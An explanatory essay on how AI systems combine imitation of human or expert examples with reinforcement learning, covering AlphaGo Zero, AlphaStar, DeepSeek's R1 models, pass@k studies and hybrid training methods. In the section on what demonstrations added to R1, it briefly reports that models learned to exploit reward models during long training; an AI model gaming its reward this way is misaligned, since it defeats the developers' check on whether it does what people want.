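The psychologist Alison Gopnik and several colleagues think the debate is mistaken in treating a language model as an individual who learns. *Imitation versus Innovation*, which she wrote with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, argues that a language model is more like writing, print or a library, a technology for passing on what people know. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues add markets and bureaucracies to the list, since these also condense what millions of people know into something usable. On this account, somebody who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing indirectly on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

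An AI that learns by imitation passes ideas on whether or not they are correct. In one experiment in *Imitation versus Innovation*, children, adults and language models had to choose an object for holding a hot cup of coffee without the usual cardboard sleeve. The children and adults mostly chose a plant pot, which would work, while the models tended to choose a coffee lid, which is associated with coffee but would not work. The models dated from 2023 or earlier and had learned almost entirely by imitation, so the result is evidence about imitation and not about current systems.

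Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle discover truths for itself, but in March 2025 they thought all such systems were still very far from doing so. The gold medals that Patel mentions came only months later. Farrell and colleagues' account fits a pretrained model well, but it fits less well once the model has made millions of attempts at problems and a check has sorted the right answers from the wrong ones. The model now has some of the contact with truth that they say it lacks. How much it has depends on the check. A proof checker applies the rules of logic whatever people believe, while a reward model mostly reflects its raters' opinions.

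## When has AI needed human examples, and when has it outgrown them?

The board game Go is the best example for Sutton's argument against starting from human knowledge. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017) and then improved by playing against itself, which is the same order in which an individual refiner learns.

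DeepMind left the human games out of the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and random play. After three days of training, it had found new moves and beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from itself

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a training loop for a neural network. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates which side will win. The program uses both to search through possible continuations, and the move it chooses is usually better than the network's first suggestion. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the side that won, so the next search starts from a better network.

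So the network still imitates, but it copies a stronger version of itself instead of people. Each round starts from what the last one achieved and adds to it by searching, much like successive generations of refiners in Ehn and Laland's model.

Human games would have given the program only a temporary head start. Silver and colleagues also trained a network on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

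Go suits this method unusually well. Every game has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so even the first games give some information about which moves are better. The opponent is always about equally strong, so there is always something to learn. The rules never change and determine the winner without error, and a computer can play an enormous number of games. Imitating human players therefore offered little benefit.

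Axios quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that AI based on reinforcement learning can do much better than AI that relies on human expertise. That was true of Go, but it soon proved untrue of a harder game.

### Why StarCraft was different

In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank in StarCraft II, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. It then played against other versions of itself, with a penalty throughout for straying far from what it had copied. In DeepMind's tests, versions trained without human data were far weaker.

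A game of StarCraft has a clear winner, just as a game of Go does, so success is as easy to check. The two games probably differ in how much an untrained player can learn from winning. A StarCraft game can involve thousands of actions, with a huge number of options for each, and random clicking almost never produces an army. If two untrained players meet, one may eventually win, but it can learn very little from the result about which of its actions helped.

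Playing against itself can also lead a program to a crude strategy that works only against opponents that haven't learned to counter it. Human games contain many strategies that people have tested against each other, so learning from them gives the program a better starting point and a wider range of strategies to try.

### Training a language model without demonstrations

An untrained language model would be in a much worse position. If it picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, and a right answer required even 20 particular tokens in a row, it would produce that answer on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so RL from scratch would never begin.

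R1-Zero started from a model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Before any RL, this model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. If it had a 15.6% chance of solving every problem, 93% of its groups of sixteen answers would contain at least one right answer. In practice some problems are much easier than others, but the model would still produce plenty of right answers to learn from.

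DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the usual demonstrations because it expected human ways of reasoning to limit what the model would explore (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, *Nature*). By the end of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems. Taking the most common of sixteen answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%, far above the average human contestant's score.

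The model's answers also grew longer during training. It increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not demonstrated any of this to the model, but the pretraining text already contained a lot of worked reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of the web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

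To test whether RL can improve reasoning without earlier exposure to a reasoning model's output, DeepSeek ran it on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model released in August 2024, the month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 training steps, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 contest, held after the model's release, the figures were 18.1% and 4.6%. So RL can improve reasoning in a model that has never seen a reasoning model's output, although its pretraining data surely included human solutions.

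DeepSeek had first tried RL on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but it brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models started to repeat themselves. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. DeepSeek concluded that RL needs a large enough model, but the result for Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that a small model can benefit too, probably if its pretraining has made right answers common enough.

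In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the point where every attempt fails a "learning cliff". A good prior lets a model succeed on some attempts from the start.

### What demonstrations added to R1

DeepSeek put the demonstrations back for R1, the model it released for general use. The table shows the model's results during training, as reported by Guo and colleagues. All figures are percentages except the programming rating, which works like a chess rating.

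| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese maths olympiad, 2024 | Programming rating | Following instructions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after a few thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on selected answers and general data | 78.1 | 77.3 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
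| Finished R1, after more RL | 79.8 | 78.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

A few thousand demonstrations alone quickly raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. But this was well below what R1-Zero had reached by trial and error. Even after all its later training, R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME and clearly worse on the Chinese olympiad.

Demonstrations helped most with qualities that R1-Zero's reward did not measure. R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer, and did poorly on open-ended requests. Its reward discouraged none of this, because the program that marked its answers checked only the final result and the format. R1 became much better at following instructions as soon as it was trained on demonstrations.

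The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations, because R1 also trained on different tasks and received a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. Still, these numbers show no clear benefit from human examples for competition maths, where answers could be checked reliably and the base model could already solve some problems.

How far DeepSeek could take RL on other tasks depended on how reliably it could check the model's answers. It did not use a reward model for reasoning problems, because it had seen models learn to exploit such rewards during long training. It had no better option for helpfulness and safety, so it used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that more training with them could lead to the same exploitation. For tasks such as writing, it relied more on human examples.

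The table compares the three systems and adds R1's training on open-ended tasks as a separate case.

| System | What it copied | Success of early unaided attempts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Nothing | One side wins every game | The rules of Go |
| AlphaStar | Recordings of human games | A win says little about which actions helped | The rules of StarCraft |
| R1-Zero, on maths | Web pages and books | 15.6% on the AIME | Known answers |
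| R1, on open-ended requests | Web pages, books and demonstrations | Hard to measure | Reward models |

Three systems can't establish a general rule, but they fit a simple explanation. AI can do without human examples when untrained attempts succeed often enough to learn from and the check used to score them is hard to exploit. If untrained attempts succeed too rarely, examples make success common enough for trial and error to take over, and may then become less useful. If the check is easy to exploit, the system needs examples for longer because it has no better source of information about what people want.

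### Learning from a model that has already learned

An AI that needs examples can get them from another AI instead of from people. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and compared one of these models with one trained by RL alone. Both started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The RL model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems after more than 10,000 training steps. The model trained on examples solved 72.6% and also did better on every other test that DeepSeek reported.

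A copy with only 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the problems, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3%. For a small model, copying a good expert was easier and more effective than trial and error.

Rogers' model would predict this for an imitator with a well-informed cultural parent. As usual with imitation, somebody had to do the original learning first, in this case by training R1. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly suggests that, although distillation is economical, getting beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

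### Does RL add abilities, or only select them?

If R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems, RL may only have made it use its best existing methods more often, rather than teaching it to reason. Researchers test this by comparing models before and after RL on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

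pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers therefore generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k answers would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If two out of ten answers are right, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Researchers then average the result over all the problems in a test.

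A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@256 falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 11%, but with 256 attempts it almost always solves both. If RL raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 drops to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RL did better than their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images when given one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

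In two tests, RL-trained models solved almost no problems that their base models had not. On the AIME 2024, a small base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of these.

With pass@k, a model may get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Luck can't explain the programming results either, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

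### How much does RL narrow a model?

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 maths problems. They tested it on these problems and on 821 new ones of the same kind.

| RL steps | Practised problems: pass@1 | Practised problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
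| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 training steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 15 points, while pass@256 fell by less than one. Over the next 300 steps, the model kept getting better at the problems it had practised, but pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from practising the same problems for too long rather than from RL itself.

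Other results in the same study support this milder reading. Models trained with six different RL algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on pass@256 for new problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model. This is good evidence that the training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, but weaker evidence that RL must narrow it.

A small KL penalty didn't preserve the range, as Dymetman's argument would suggest. It left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Generating 32 answers to each problem instead of 8 helped slightly.

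Distillation did widen the range. A 7-billion-parameter model that had copied R1 beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, while the RL they studied only makes existing ones more frequent. Demonstrations may do the same within RL. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect for a method that starts some attempts with part of an expert's solution.

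Yue and colleagues point to the huge number of possible texts to explain why these models couldn't keep improving on their own as AlphaGo Zero did. The prior makes it possible to find any right answers at all, but it also determines which texts the model tries. An attempt that departs from the prior will usually be nonsense and earn no reward, so RL pushes the model back towards texts the prior already favoured. In Go, even a strange move leads to a legal position, and the game still has a winner.

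### Replies to Yue and colleagues

These experiments were small by the standards of the leading labs. Training for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 answers per problem, produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number R1-Zero generated in training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result.

ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a model for longer on a wider mix of tasks. It used a KL penalty and regularly reset the starting point, as DeepSeek had done. The model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, and the range of problems it could solve widened most on tasks where the base model had been weak. Later work on overtraining and on combining simple skills, described in the previous section, also found that RL can help models solve problems they couldn't solve before. So the narrowing looks more like a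 result of particular training choices than a general rule of RL.

Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts a model is allowed. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts can solve it in principle, but it will almost always fail when asked once. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a solution with enough attempts, but they answer that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, well within practical limits. That is fair, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a model that goes from needing slightly more attempts than the cut-off to succeeding 90% of the time has gained something that matters to its users.

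Whether pass@1 or pass@256 matters more depends on whether the user can check the answers. Somebody asking for medical advice gets one answer and can't easily tell whether it's right, so pass@1 matters more. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 256 programs and keep the one that works, so a wide range of attempts is more valuable than a reliable first one. For a population of AI systems looking for new solutions, a drop in pass@256 would mean losing rare methods that might have been useful later.

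### Copying the habit of checking

If RL depends on what a model has copied, it would help to know which parts matter. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found that the same RL training on the puzzle Countdown had very different effects on two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Countdown, the player combines some numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

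Qwen and Llama were both poor at the puzzles at first, but after 250 steps of RL, Qwen solved about 60% of them and Llama about 30%. The difference seemed to come from how each model approached the puzzles. Even before RL, Qwen often checked its results and gave up on methods that weren't working, while Llama rarely did. Qwen also set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama.

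Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama examples of these habits written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before RL. With this preparation, Llama improved as much as Qwen. Examples of the same length made of meaningless tokens did not help, so the benefit came from the habits and not just from writing longer answers.

In the most surprising test, every example reached the wrong answer but showed a model checking its work and backtracking. Llama improved just as much as it did with correct examples. It had copied a way of searching for answers, and RL could then train it to find the right ones.

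Gandhi and colleagues tested whether ordinary pretraining could have the same effect. They built two collections of mathematical text, each with 8.3 million tokens, one with many examples of these habits and the other with very few. A language model rewrote both in the same format, so that they differed mainly in how often the habits appeared. The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on one collection or the other, then applied the same RL. Llama reached Qwen's level after training on the first collection, but improved only a little after training on the second.

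Because this comparison changes the pretraining text and keeps the RL the same, it shows that what a model copies can determine how much it gains from trial and error. The evidence comes from one puzzle and two small models, so it would be risky to generalise too far, and other tasks may call for other habits. But the same explanation could account for part of R1-Zero's success, since its base model had been trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning.

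After Llama had copied all four habits from examples, RL made it check and backtrack more often and use the other two habits less. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks in words and tried one combination after another until it found one that worked.

The result adds to the evolutionary models, in which a critical learner is born with the tendency to check, by showing that a language model can acquire that tendency through imitation. The most useful thing a model learns from human text may therefore be how people discover their mistakes, more than what they concluded. But people seldom write this down. Gandhi and colleagues found few examples of checking or backtracking in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, presumably because authors tend to publish the finished solution and leave out the failed attempts.

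### Results that no human had written down

By late 2026, AI systems had gone beyond human text by proving theorems that nobody had proved before. An earlier example is AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic check scores the result, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

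Silver and Sutton were right that human data couldn't contain such results. But the systems that found them started by learning from human data, so a prior copied from people doesn't confine an AI to what people already know. The earlier argument about separate steps helps explain this, since a proof can be new even if most of its steps resemble ones that mathematicians have written many times.

But copying alone could hardly produce a very long proof. Suppose a proof needs a million lines and a system has a one-in-100,000 chance of making a mistake on each. If it never checked its work, it would get the whole proof right about once in 22,000 attempts. With a proof checker, it can find and fix a mistake before moving on.

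We can't tell from these proofs how much of the achievement was due to RL, because pretraining, the number of attempts, the proof checker and human guidance could all have contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Both sides of the pass@k dispute could therefore claim a new proof as evidence. One side could say that RL taught the model mathematics that its base model could never have done. The other could say that the base model already had a small chance of finding each step, and that RL and a proof checker made a very long search practical. To decide between them, someone would have to give the pre-RL model the same problem, tools, guidance and number of attempts.

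## How should copying and trial and error be combined in training?

Developers usually train a model by copying first and then by trial and error, as DeepSeek did with R1. They can also use expert examples during RL, and researchers have tried many ways of doing this since 2025. Most of these methods are meant for questions where all the model's own attempts fail, because it would otherwise learn nothing from them.

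### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

The problem comes from the arithmetic of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the form of RL that DeepSeek used for R1. If the reward R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO gives each answer this score, which researchers call the advantage:

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

The further an answer's score is above or below zero, the more training raises or lowers its probability. If every answer is wrong, every score is zero, so training doesn't change the answers' probabilities.

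If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains no success is 0.99⁸, or 92%. The model learns nothing from such a group.

Adding one correct demonstration to eight failures raises the average reward to 1/9 and the standard deviation to √(1/9 × 8/9), or about 0.31. The demonstration then scores about +2.8 and each failure about −0.35. Training now pulls the model towards the demonstration and slightly away from each of its own failures.

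A demonstration has less influence as the model improves. In a group of eight with k right answers, each right answer scores √((8 − k)/k), which falls as k rises, and each wrong one scores −√(k/(8 − k)).

| Right answers out of eight | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
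| 8 | 0 | none |

If one of the eight is always a correct demonstration, that demonstration scores 2.65 when all the model's own attempts fail and zero when they all succeed.

### Demonstrations first, RL afterwards

Su and colleagues tested the usual method, imitation followed by RL, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B using about 46,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The base model averaged 25.4% on five maths tests. Imitation alone raised this to 50.3%, RL alone to 50.4%, and the combination to 54.3%.

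The result was very different outside mathematics. On two tests of general reasoning, RL alone raised the average score from 28.9% to 63.9%, while imitation followed by RL raised it only to 44.5%. Imitating maths solutions first seems to have limited how much RL improved reasoning beyond maths.

Training on demonstrations can even make a model worse. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's solutions to 1,000 difficult problems. Its average on maths tests fell from 24.6% to about 16%, and RL afterwards raised it only to 17.4%. RL without the fine-tuning left the average at 24.5%.

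Both results may well be right. Su and colleagues had far more demonstrations and started from a base model with much more room to improve. A small model that trains on a few long, difficult solutions can memorise their wording without learning the method. Yu and colleagues describe a related trade-off, where imitating too closely can destroy the variety that RL needs to explore.

The two-stage method copies first and then uses trial and error, as a refiner does. But if the check only marks answers right or wrong, GRPO changes nothing on questions that the model already gets right every time. Trial and error then improves only the behaviour that sometimes fails, which is closer to critical learning. The resemblance is only loose because the model must still attempt every question to find out where it fails, whereas a critical learner avoids those attempts.

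### Demonstrations mixed into RL

LUFFY, a 2025 method, adds a demonstration to the group of answers that GRPO scores together. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduces a version in which each group contains seven of the model's own answers and one solution from another source.

An expert's demonstration is difficult to learn from because the model did not write it. It may contain tokens to which the model gave almost no probability, so learning them takes large changes to the model. LUFFY adjusts for this mismatch with a modified form of importance sampling, a standard way to reweight data from a different source. Wang and colleagues argue that the mismatch can still distort what the model learns and make training unstable.

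In Su and colleagues' tests, LUFFY averaged 55.5% on maths, slightly more than imitation followed by RL. It also reached 66.7% on general reasoning, so it avoided most of the damage from imitating first.

LUFFY copies and learns by trial and error at the same time, so it has no exact counterpart among the evolutionary learners. In practice it works somewhat like conditional learning, because a demonstration scores highest where the model's own attempts fail.

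### Help only when the model fails

Other methods make this condition explicit. HPT trains on a demonstration if all the model's attempts at a question fail, and otherwise uses GRPO. ReLIFT collects the questions the model does worst on during RL and fine-tunes the model on expert solutions to them.

These methods resemble conditional learners, which copy to get a working behaviour straight away. But a model in training copies so that its later attempts will succeed, because it will have no expert to copy once people use it.

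A model may need only the beginning of an expert's solution. Su and colleagues' method, TRAPO, first has the model try each problem four times without help. If the average reward is below 0.5, the next two attempts begin with the first 20% of an expert's solution. If the average is then below 0.7, the seventh attempt begins with half of the solution, and the eighth may begin with all of it.

TRAPO trains a model to imitate the opening of an expert's solution and uses RL to train it on its own continuation. Giving the model the openings as help, without training it to imitate them, raised the average maths score from 50.4% to 52.7%. Adding ordinary imitation then lowered the score to 32.3%, far below RL alone.

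Su and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes that imitation makes to the model. If the model gives the expert's next token a probability p, ordinary imitation weights the change by 1/p, so a token with a probability of one half has a weight of 2 and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a weight of 1,000. Such large changes can temporarily make the model produce text that neither it nor the expert would normally write, such as endless repetition. In ordinary fine-tuning, further training can correct this, but when RL follows immediately, the model has to explore with these broken outputs.

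TRAPO caps each token's weight at 10, which raised the average score to 56.6%. With the cap, the model still learns from very unlikely tokens, but not at the expense of everything else.

Wang and colleagues point out another weakness of prefixes. If the model always starts from a prefix, it gets no practice at the earlier steps, so it may learn to finish solutions from a point it can't reach alone.

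Wang and colleagues' method, PICO, uses joint decoding only when all eight of the student's answers are wrong. A teacher model that can see the expert's solution then helps the student write one more answer. The student chooses each token according to its own probabilities, but only from tokens that both models rank highly.

For example, suppose the student's next word has a 60% chance of being "subtract", 30% of being "divide" and 10% of being "multiply", and the teacher's list contains only the last two. The student then picks "divide" 75% of the time and "multiply" 25% of the time. These two shared options had 40% of the student's original probability, so the KL divergence from its usual behaviour at this token is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. PICO lengthens the teacher's list until the shared options have at least a set share of the student's original probability. If even the longest allowed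 list falls short of that minimum, the student chooses freely.

If the resulting answer passes the check, it replaces one of the failures. This put a correct answer into up to 80% of the groups that had none. PICO averaged 37.2% on four maths tests, compared with 32.7% for GRPO. When the teacher wrote the extra answer by itself, the average was 33.8%, so a correct answer was more useful if the student could plausibly have written it.

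**Adjustable help.** RASFT, which Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, introduce, does not switch help on and off. It has the model imitate a mixture of the expert's solution and its own correct answers. If a share z of the model's attempts succeed, the expert's solution gets this weight before the weights are scaled to add up to 1:

W = W_min + (1 − z)(W_max − W_min)

Suppose W_min is 1, W_max is 3, and each correct attempt has a weight of 1. If one of three attempts succeeds, the expert's solution has 70% of the total weight, and if all three succeed, it has 25%. Like a conditional learner, the model relies more on the expert when more of its own attempts fail, but the expert's solution always keeps some weight.

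On six maths tests, RASFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 27.7%, compared with 13.5% for ordinary imitation. Most of that gain came from DFT, the earlier method RASFT builds on, which reached 24.2% by itself. DFT multiplies each token's weight by p, the probability the model assigns to that token, to cancel the 1/p in ordinary imitation. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RASFT beat DFT by only 0.3 points.

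RASFT's average rose from 27.7% with three attempts per problem to 29.3% with five, then fell to 26.4% with nine. One possible reason is that too many of the model's own answers leave the expert's with too little influence. Miao and colleagues also note that the method, like the others in this group, needs a reliable automatic check.

**Hints about strategy.** An expert can also help by suggesting a strategy, without showing any working. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses hints that name the type of problem and outline an approach, but leave out the calculations and the answer. The model attempts each problem eight times without the hint and four times with it. Training then moves its unaided behaviour towards its successful behaviour with the hint.

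The strength of this pull depends on how much the hint helps. Under the formula, the pull reaches its maximum of 0.8 if the hint raises the success rate from 0% to 50%. It is 0.29 if the hint raises the rate from 50% to 75%, and 0.05 if the model always succeeds with or without the hint. An ordinary conditional learner checks only whether its own attempt failed, while this method also measures whether copying would have helped.

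Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 52.1% on four maths tests with the method, compared with 49.9% with demonstrations followed by RL. The method can't help if the model fails even with the hint, because it then has no successful answer to learn from.

### Rewards for matching an expert's steps

Deng and colleagues found a way to reward a model that never reaches the right answer. Their method, supervised reinforcement learning (SRL), splits an expert's solution into steps and turns each step except the last into an exercise. The model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons in its own words, and writes the next step. The reward measures how closely that step matches the expert's:

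R = 2M / T

M is the number of matching elements and T is the total number in both versions. If the expert's step has 40 elements, the model's has 60, and 35 match, the reward is 70/100, or 0.7. Some wrong attempts now earn more than others, so GRPO has different rewards to compare. SRL doesn't score the model's private reasoning, so the model can reach the step in its own way.

Training with SRL on the 1,000 difficult problems that had made ordinary imitation backfire raised the reported average from 24.6% to 27.6%, and RL afterwards raised it to 28.3%. These gains are somewhat uncertain. The individual SRL scores average 26.9%, not the reported 27.6%, so one of the published figures is probably a misprint. Several scores also come from single attempts at contests with only 30 problems, where one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Without those scores, SRL averages about 27% and RL alone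 about 26%.

SRL also depends on discarding exercises on which all attempts earn nearly the same reward. Without this step, it averaged 24.7%, no better than the original model.

SRL by itself is a pure imitator that uses trial and error to get better at imitating. A correct step that differs from the expert's may earn little reward. Adding a stage of RL on the final answer can correct this, and the two stages together resemble a refiner. Deng and colleagues add that SRL needs solutions that divide neatly into steps and a model that can already make sensible attempts.

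### Letting an expert take over

A model that copies an expert's complete solutions learns little about handling the kind of trouble it will get into, because the expert rarely gets into it. If the model has a 5% chance of leaving the expert's path at each turn, it has only a 21% chance of still being on it after 30 turns. Once it leaves, it is in a situation the demonstrations never covered.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a student model begins a task and an expert finishes it. In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a software bug in the wrong places before the expert took over, found the bug and fixed it. The student trains only on the expert's part, and only if the final program passes its tests. It therefore learns how to recover from its own mistakes, whereas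 having the expert begin the task teaches it to continue from a good start.

One test of this used real software problems and a 32-billion-parameter model that initially scored 31.2%. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised its score to 36.0%. Training instead on a mixture of 961 corrected runs and 2,000 complete expert runs raised it to 40.0%. The comparison is fairly well matched because the two training sets are almost the same size, though producing the corrected runs also took work from the student.

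Some runs that passed the tests were still poor examples because they contained long loops in which the student kept reading the same files. Removing these runs, fewer than 4% of the total, raised the model's score from 36.4% to 40.0%. Training on the student's part of the runs as well as the expert's eliminated almost all of the overall gain, leaving the model at 31.8%.

This is roughly conditional learning, since the student tries before it copies. But the expert takes over at a random turn, whether or not the student is struggling.

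### Which comparisons are fair?

Each of these methods does well in the paper that introduced it, so comparisons by other researchers are more informative. The table gives average scores from three papers. The papers use different tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | RL alone | Demonstrations, then RL | LUFFY | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.4 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
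| Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | not tested | 26.9 | 28.5 | 29.9 |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not tested | 49.9 | 48.8 | 52.1 |
| Shi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | not tested | 25.2 | 26.5 | 27.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.9 | not tested | 29.8 | 32.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 31.8 | not tested | 33.6 | 35.4 |

Shi and colleagues provide the best test of LUFFY against demonstrations followed by RL, because they gave every method the same warm-up on demonstrations and the same total number of samples. LUFFY scored higher with two models and lower with the third, by less than two points each time.

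Wang and colleagues used the same RL settings for every method, but PICO also had help from a teacher model. The comparison was more even in their tests on household and science tasks in simulated environments, where the teacher was the same model as the student but had access to expert guidance. PICO averaged 74.3% on these tasks, compared with 67.5% for GRPO. However, PICO still had to generate extra answers, and Wang and colleagues didn't test demonstrations followed by RL.

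Su and colleagues supplied a second expert solution to each problem, which may account for part of TRAPO's lead. The training data differed much more in Deng and colleagues' test on software problems. When the model was given the names of the files to edit, SRL fixed 14.8% of the problems, compared with 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B, a model trained by imitation. Deng and colleagues call this a fair comparison, but SRL learned from 5,000 expert runs, while Lauffer and colleagues list only 491 for SWE-Gym-7B.

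Software errors may also have made some mixed methods look better than they are. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports bugs in the code used to train the imitation baselines for LUFFY and ReLIFT. The developers of Prefix-RFT, another mixed method, took their baselines from LUFFY. The paper finds that training on demonstrations first and then with RL works better than mixed methods.

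The evidence therefore doesn't establish that mixing demonstrations into RL works better than training on them before RL. The case for some expert help is stronger when a model rarely succeeds alone, as long as the demonstrations don't push it too far from what it can already do. A developer with many good demonstrations could reasonably start with the simple two-stage method and add help during RL only for problems the model still never solves.

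### Learning from earlier generations

In all these methods, the developer decides when the model copies. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) let RL agents work out for themselves how much to follow others. Their agents memorised sequences of digits, visited goals in the right order on a small grid, or looked for short routes between cities whose positions they couldn't see.

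Each new agent started untrained and could watch agents from the previous generation. It received rewards only for doing the task well, not for copying them. The chance of seeing them fell steadily from 100% to zero over its training, so it had to learn to do the task without them before the next generation watched it. This is close to how the refiner learns, although the agents could ignore the demonstrations.

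On the digit task, agents that had learned from one earlier generation did better than a single agent that trained for as long as five generations. On the grid, successive generations also overtook an agent that trained for just as long.

Some of this advantage came from starting afresh. An agent that trains for a long time can get stuck in habits it formed early, and resetting part of its network helped even when there was no other agent to copy. Combining resets with copying helped more. The comparison also controls for the length of training but not for the population's total experience. Each generation had three to eight agents, so the population may have used several times as much experience as the single agent.

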